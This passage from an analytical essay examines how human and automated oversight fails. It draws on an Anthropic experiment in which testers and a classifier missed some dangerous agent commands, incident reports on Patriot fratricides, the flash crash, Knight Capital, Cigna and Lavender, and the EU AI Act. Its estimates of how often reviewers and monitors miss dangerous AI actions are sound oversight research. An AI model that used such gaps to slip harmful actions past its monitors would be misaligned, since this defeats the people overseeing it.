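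The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands allows a check, because the researchers knew the true total. The testers stopped 143 commands and the classifier stopped 937, including 137 that the testers also stopped. From those numbers, the method would estimate a total of 978 commands, with 35 that neither had stopped. The true total was 1,053, and neither had stopped 110 of them.

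Comparing reviewers' judgments also can't reveal a better option that an agent never tried. If an agent spends a day rewriting a slow program when a free program would have worked, both reviewers may find the new code sound, and the log will contain no error.

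## Incident reports: air defence, trading, insurance claims and target lists

Ordinary logs leave out errors that nobody notices, but it is hard to miss a missile hitting the wrong aircraft or a firm losing hundreds of millions of dollars in a morning. Investigators then work out what the supervisors saw and how long they had to act. Their findings are some of the most detailed evidence of how supervision fails, but they can't show how often it fails, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator quietly stops a bad action.

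### A minute to identify an aircraft

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

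The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

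That looks like a simple case of too little time, but the board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have required no analysis at all. The Army had trained them to do the opposite: react quickly, engage early and trust the system. (If the missile had been real, of course, waiting might have killed them.)

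The battery's crew also knew very little about what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its aircrew didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was based on missiles from all over the world, and was so broad that a jet coming in to land could match it. The board thought the description should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

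The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out how rare real targets were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. US units mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft only twice, or once per 20,500 sorties, but there were so few real missiles that these mistakes made up 18% of the 11 US engagements. Only one of the 11 was against a supposed anti-radiation missile, and the target was actually the Tornado. A crew who knew these proportions would have had good reason to doubt the symbol on their screen, but crews had been trained on generic threats, not false alarms.

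### An order that fired a missile

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before the system fired. They kept the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until somebody made it ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

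The officer may not have known which mode the batteries were in, or may have forgotten under pressure. Either way, he could have prevented the launch but didn't know that his order would cause it, so in Sterz and colleagues' terms he had causal power without epistemic access.

People disagreed about who was at fault. According to a 2004 newspaper article by Thomas Ricks, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, a military investigation attributed the shooting to the operators at two Patriot batteries. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold them responsible. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers that criticism hindsight, and doubts the crew ever knew for certain they had fired at an aircraft.

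A lot of evidence supports Hawley. Tests had repeatedly shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but crews weren't taught this in training. The Army's own board criticised the training for its rote drills, and Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. The general who later asked for his help described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. US policy required "positive human control" throughout, but nobody had clearly defined it, and he writes that developers and users could claim to meet it with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

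The obvious remedy was to require an operator's consent for each launch, and the Army later added this. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, under which an operator has to agree explicitly before the system engages a target. But if 20 missiles arrived within two minutes and each decision took 30 seconds, a crew that had to approve every launch would get to only four of them. Hawley accepts that such a mass attack calls for near-autonomous operation. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, which he says effectively removed them from the fight, but by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

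Speed limits how well people can supervise a Patriot, but it doesn't explain these two incidents very well. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed better information and permission to wait, while the officer in the second case needed to know what his order would do.

### Five seconds without trading

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, then recovered much of the loss, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The fall started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4 billion.

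The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If panic drove trading up from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would increase its sales from 900 a minute to 9,000. In an earlier sale of similar size that took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas this sale took about 20 minutes.

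Somebody had chosen that rule beforehand, with plenty of time to think, using volume as a sign of how much selling the market could absorb. Volume turned out to be a poor guide. Regulators found that in one 14-second stretch, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, because they were mostly passing the same contracts around. By 2:45:28 p.m., according to a passage from the regulators' report in *The Flash Crash*, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, under 1% of that morning's level.

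Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. That is about half the time a practised driver takes to brake at a red light.

The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, without any human decision. The software checks whether the orders already waiting could set off a cascade, in which each sale pushes the price down far enough to trigger another. If they could, it pauses trading for five to ten seconds so that new orders can come in, according to testimony from the CFTC, the US futures regulator. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW, reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover.

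CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. The company built the pause, so it had an interest in saying this, but there are two good reasons to believe it. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the seller's exit didn't start the recovery. And the stock market, which had no such pause, kept falling when the E-Mini stopped, according to CME Group's testimony. But this was one event, and the two markets differed in other ways, so the comparison is far from a controlled experiment, and prices might have turned at that moment anyway.

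Five seconds is far too short to find out why a market is crashing. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that regulators published their final findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. The pause helped without anyone having to understand the crash, because it stopped the fastest sellers from reacting to one another and gave buyers time to place orders. In terms of the timing condition, it postponed the harm without making anyone think faster.

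The pause didn't protect individual shares, some of which sold for a penny. Unlike a missile strike, the trades could be reversed, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

Automatic pauses have since become routine. The exchange's current version, described in CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, pauses trading when a price moves too far within a set time. According to Interactive Brokers, it did so several times on 9 April 2025, after an announcement about tariffs. US regulators also introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares and funds.

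A pause helps only if someone can use the time, and how much time they need depends on the cause. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Too many pauses can also do damage. On 24 August 2015, the newer mechanism halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and some traders complained that they couldn't price a fund while the shares in it weren't trading.

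### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it received 212 small orders from customers, and its software turned them into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

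The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives the details in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. When the switch was used again, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

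An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails naming the router and the old function, starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. The program they were watching didn't sound alarms, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing position came from. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

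Staff then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. That activated the old function on those servers too, and the problem got worse.

Knight's staff could not have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, but they had 45 minutes to disconnect the machine, and they didn't need to know what was wrong to do that. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its staff on when to disconnect it. Stopping would have been expensive for a firm of that size, which is a reason to settle the rule before the firm is losing $10 million a minute.

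A simple comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it would also have exposed the fault almost at once, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no such check. Reviewing even a thousand trades might have revealed nothing, because each looked ordinary by itself. Market-wide pauses were a poor substitute for this comparison because they react to prices. Among the 154 shares involved, the SEC lists 37 that moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for most of the trading.

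Incentives can't explain why staff failed to stop the losses that morning, since they had every reason to. They may explain the firm's conduct in the months before. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a system generated prices from test data, and it fixed that one problem without asking what else could send bad orders. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was small compared with what it lost that morning.

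### Denials in bulk

In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents. The doctors were not under the time pressure of a missile attack or a falling market. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged the mismatches. Doctors then signed off the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 took ten seconds.

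At normal reading speed, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. That time is an average, so the doctors may have reviewed a few claims carefully. But even if they had spent no time on the rest, they could have given a full minute to only one claim in 50.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process uses simple software to match codes, not artificial intelligence, speeds up payment for routine tests, and doesn't deny anyone care because the patient has already had the treatment. A denial at that point doesn't prevent treatment, but it may leave the patient with the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action over the system go ahead. At that stage a court considers whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, not whether they are true.

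If a mismatch between codes always justifies refusing payment, a doctor's review adds nothing, whether it takes 1.2 seconds or an hour. The review matters when a patient has an unusual reason for needing the test. That reason would be in the medical records, which the reporters found the doctors didn't open. Many US states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The signature could satisfy such a rule on paper even if nobody did the review that the rule was meant to ensure.

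Cigna also stood to gain from quick denials, because an insurer saves money whenever a patient doesn't contest a refusal. For one particular test, Cigna estimated internally that 5% of patients would appeal. In a later ProPublica article, Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said managers tracked how fast doctors worked and pressed her to speed up. Cigna replied that it expects thorough and independent reviews.

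### Twenty seconds for a name on a list

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender during the war in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

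They also said that the army allowed wide use of Lavender after a check of several hundred names early in the war found it right about 90% of the time. A random audit like this is fairly informative, but if the same rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers described mistakes such as men who had the same name as a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Confirming that the target is male would catch hardly any of these.

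The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. In November 2024 a United Nations special committee criticised the army's use of AI-assisted targeting "with minimal human oversight", but the committee couldn't check army records because Israel doesn't cooperate with it. The 20-second figure therefore rests on weaker evidence than Cigna's 1.2 seconds, which came from the company's own documents. The six officers' similar accounts are hard to dismiss, but they don't establish how long a typical review took.

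Taking both reports at face value, it is possible to work out how much time a longer look would have needed.

| | Decisions | Reported time for each | Total | Total at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna denials over two months | 300,000 | 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 25,000 hours |
| Names marked by Lavender | up to 37,000 | 20 seconds | 206 hours | 3,083 hours |

About 100 doctors working six hours a day could have given every Cigna claim five minutes. Twenty officers could have done the same for every name on the Lavender list in 26 days. Five minutes is an arbitrary figure, and much too short for deciding whether to kill someone, but neither organisation faced a flow of proposals like Knight's, which no number of people could have reviewed. If the reports are right, someone decided how many proposals to accept and how many people would review them, and those decisions left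 only a few seconds for each proposal.

### What the law asks for

European lawmakers have tried to rule out supervision that exists only on paper. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
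- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But two people can still miss most errors. If each caught 14% of errors, roughly the rate for the testers who saw a dangerous command, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 26%.

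These duties are not yet in force. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has put off the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Article 14 would have addressed several failures in these cases. The officer who ordered his launchers to ready status didn't understand what his system would do, and Knight's staff had no agreed way to stop theirs. But the Act exempts military systems. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't mention share trading, and it covers the pricing of health insurance but doesn't explicitly cover the handling of claims. Gardhouse and colleagues say that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, and that its approach to oversight suits agents badly because they are meant to work largely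 without people.

Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision, no limit on how many decisions one person may face and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. An insurer could train its doctors, warn them about automation bias, give them an override button and then send them 60,000 claims a month. Regulators and courts will have to settle whether that would count as effective oversight.

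### Whether a weak check is better than none

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued that rules like this can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. It also lets vendors and officials blame the person overseeing the system when something goes wrong.

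The Patriot officer's treatment fits the second part of that argument well. A board recommended a reprimand for the man who gave the order, although other people had chosen the automatic mode, shortened the training and kept known faults from the crews.

Defenders of human review can reply that somebody has to be accountable for a decision, and that a person can explain it, hear an appeal and be dismissed. A reviewer who stops only one dangerous action in seven still does some good. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier did far better than the testers, but the testers caught six commands that it had allowed.

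The strength of that reply depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. Suppose a benefits agency has a program that would wrongly cut off 1,000 people a year, and its reviewers catch 14% of these errors. If the agency would have used the program anyway, the reviewers keep 140 people a year from wrongly losing their benefits. If it adopted the program only because people would review its decisions, the added harm is the 860 people a year who still wrongly lose their benefits, minus the number the old process would have cut off by mistake. Green's critics mostly have the first case in mind and Green the second, and there is little evidence on which is more common.

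The argument about responsibility also tends to be stronger for the people who set the rules for a review than for those who carry it out. By Sterz and colleagues' account, a supervisor who lacks the power or knowledge to change an outcome isn't responsible for it. The people who decide how many claims a doctor must sign, or whether a trading limit can block an order, usually have both the power and the knowledge. Holding them responsible gives them a reason to make the review work.

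Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to submit that case to public review. He doesn't propose removing people. Planting known errors in reviewers' work would provide some of this evidence with little effort. Without such a requirement, organisations can satisfy an oversight rule just by describing their procedures. A rule already required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls met the SEC's standard. He signed a certificate in March 2012, believing that they did, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The reviews behind the certificate had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.
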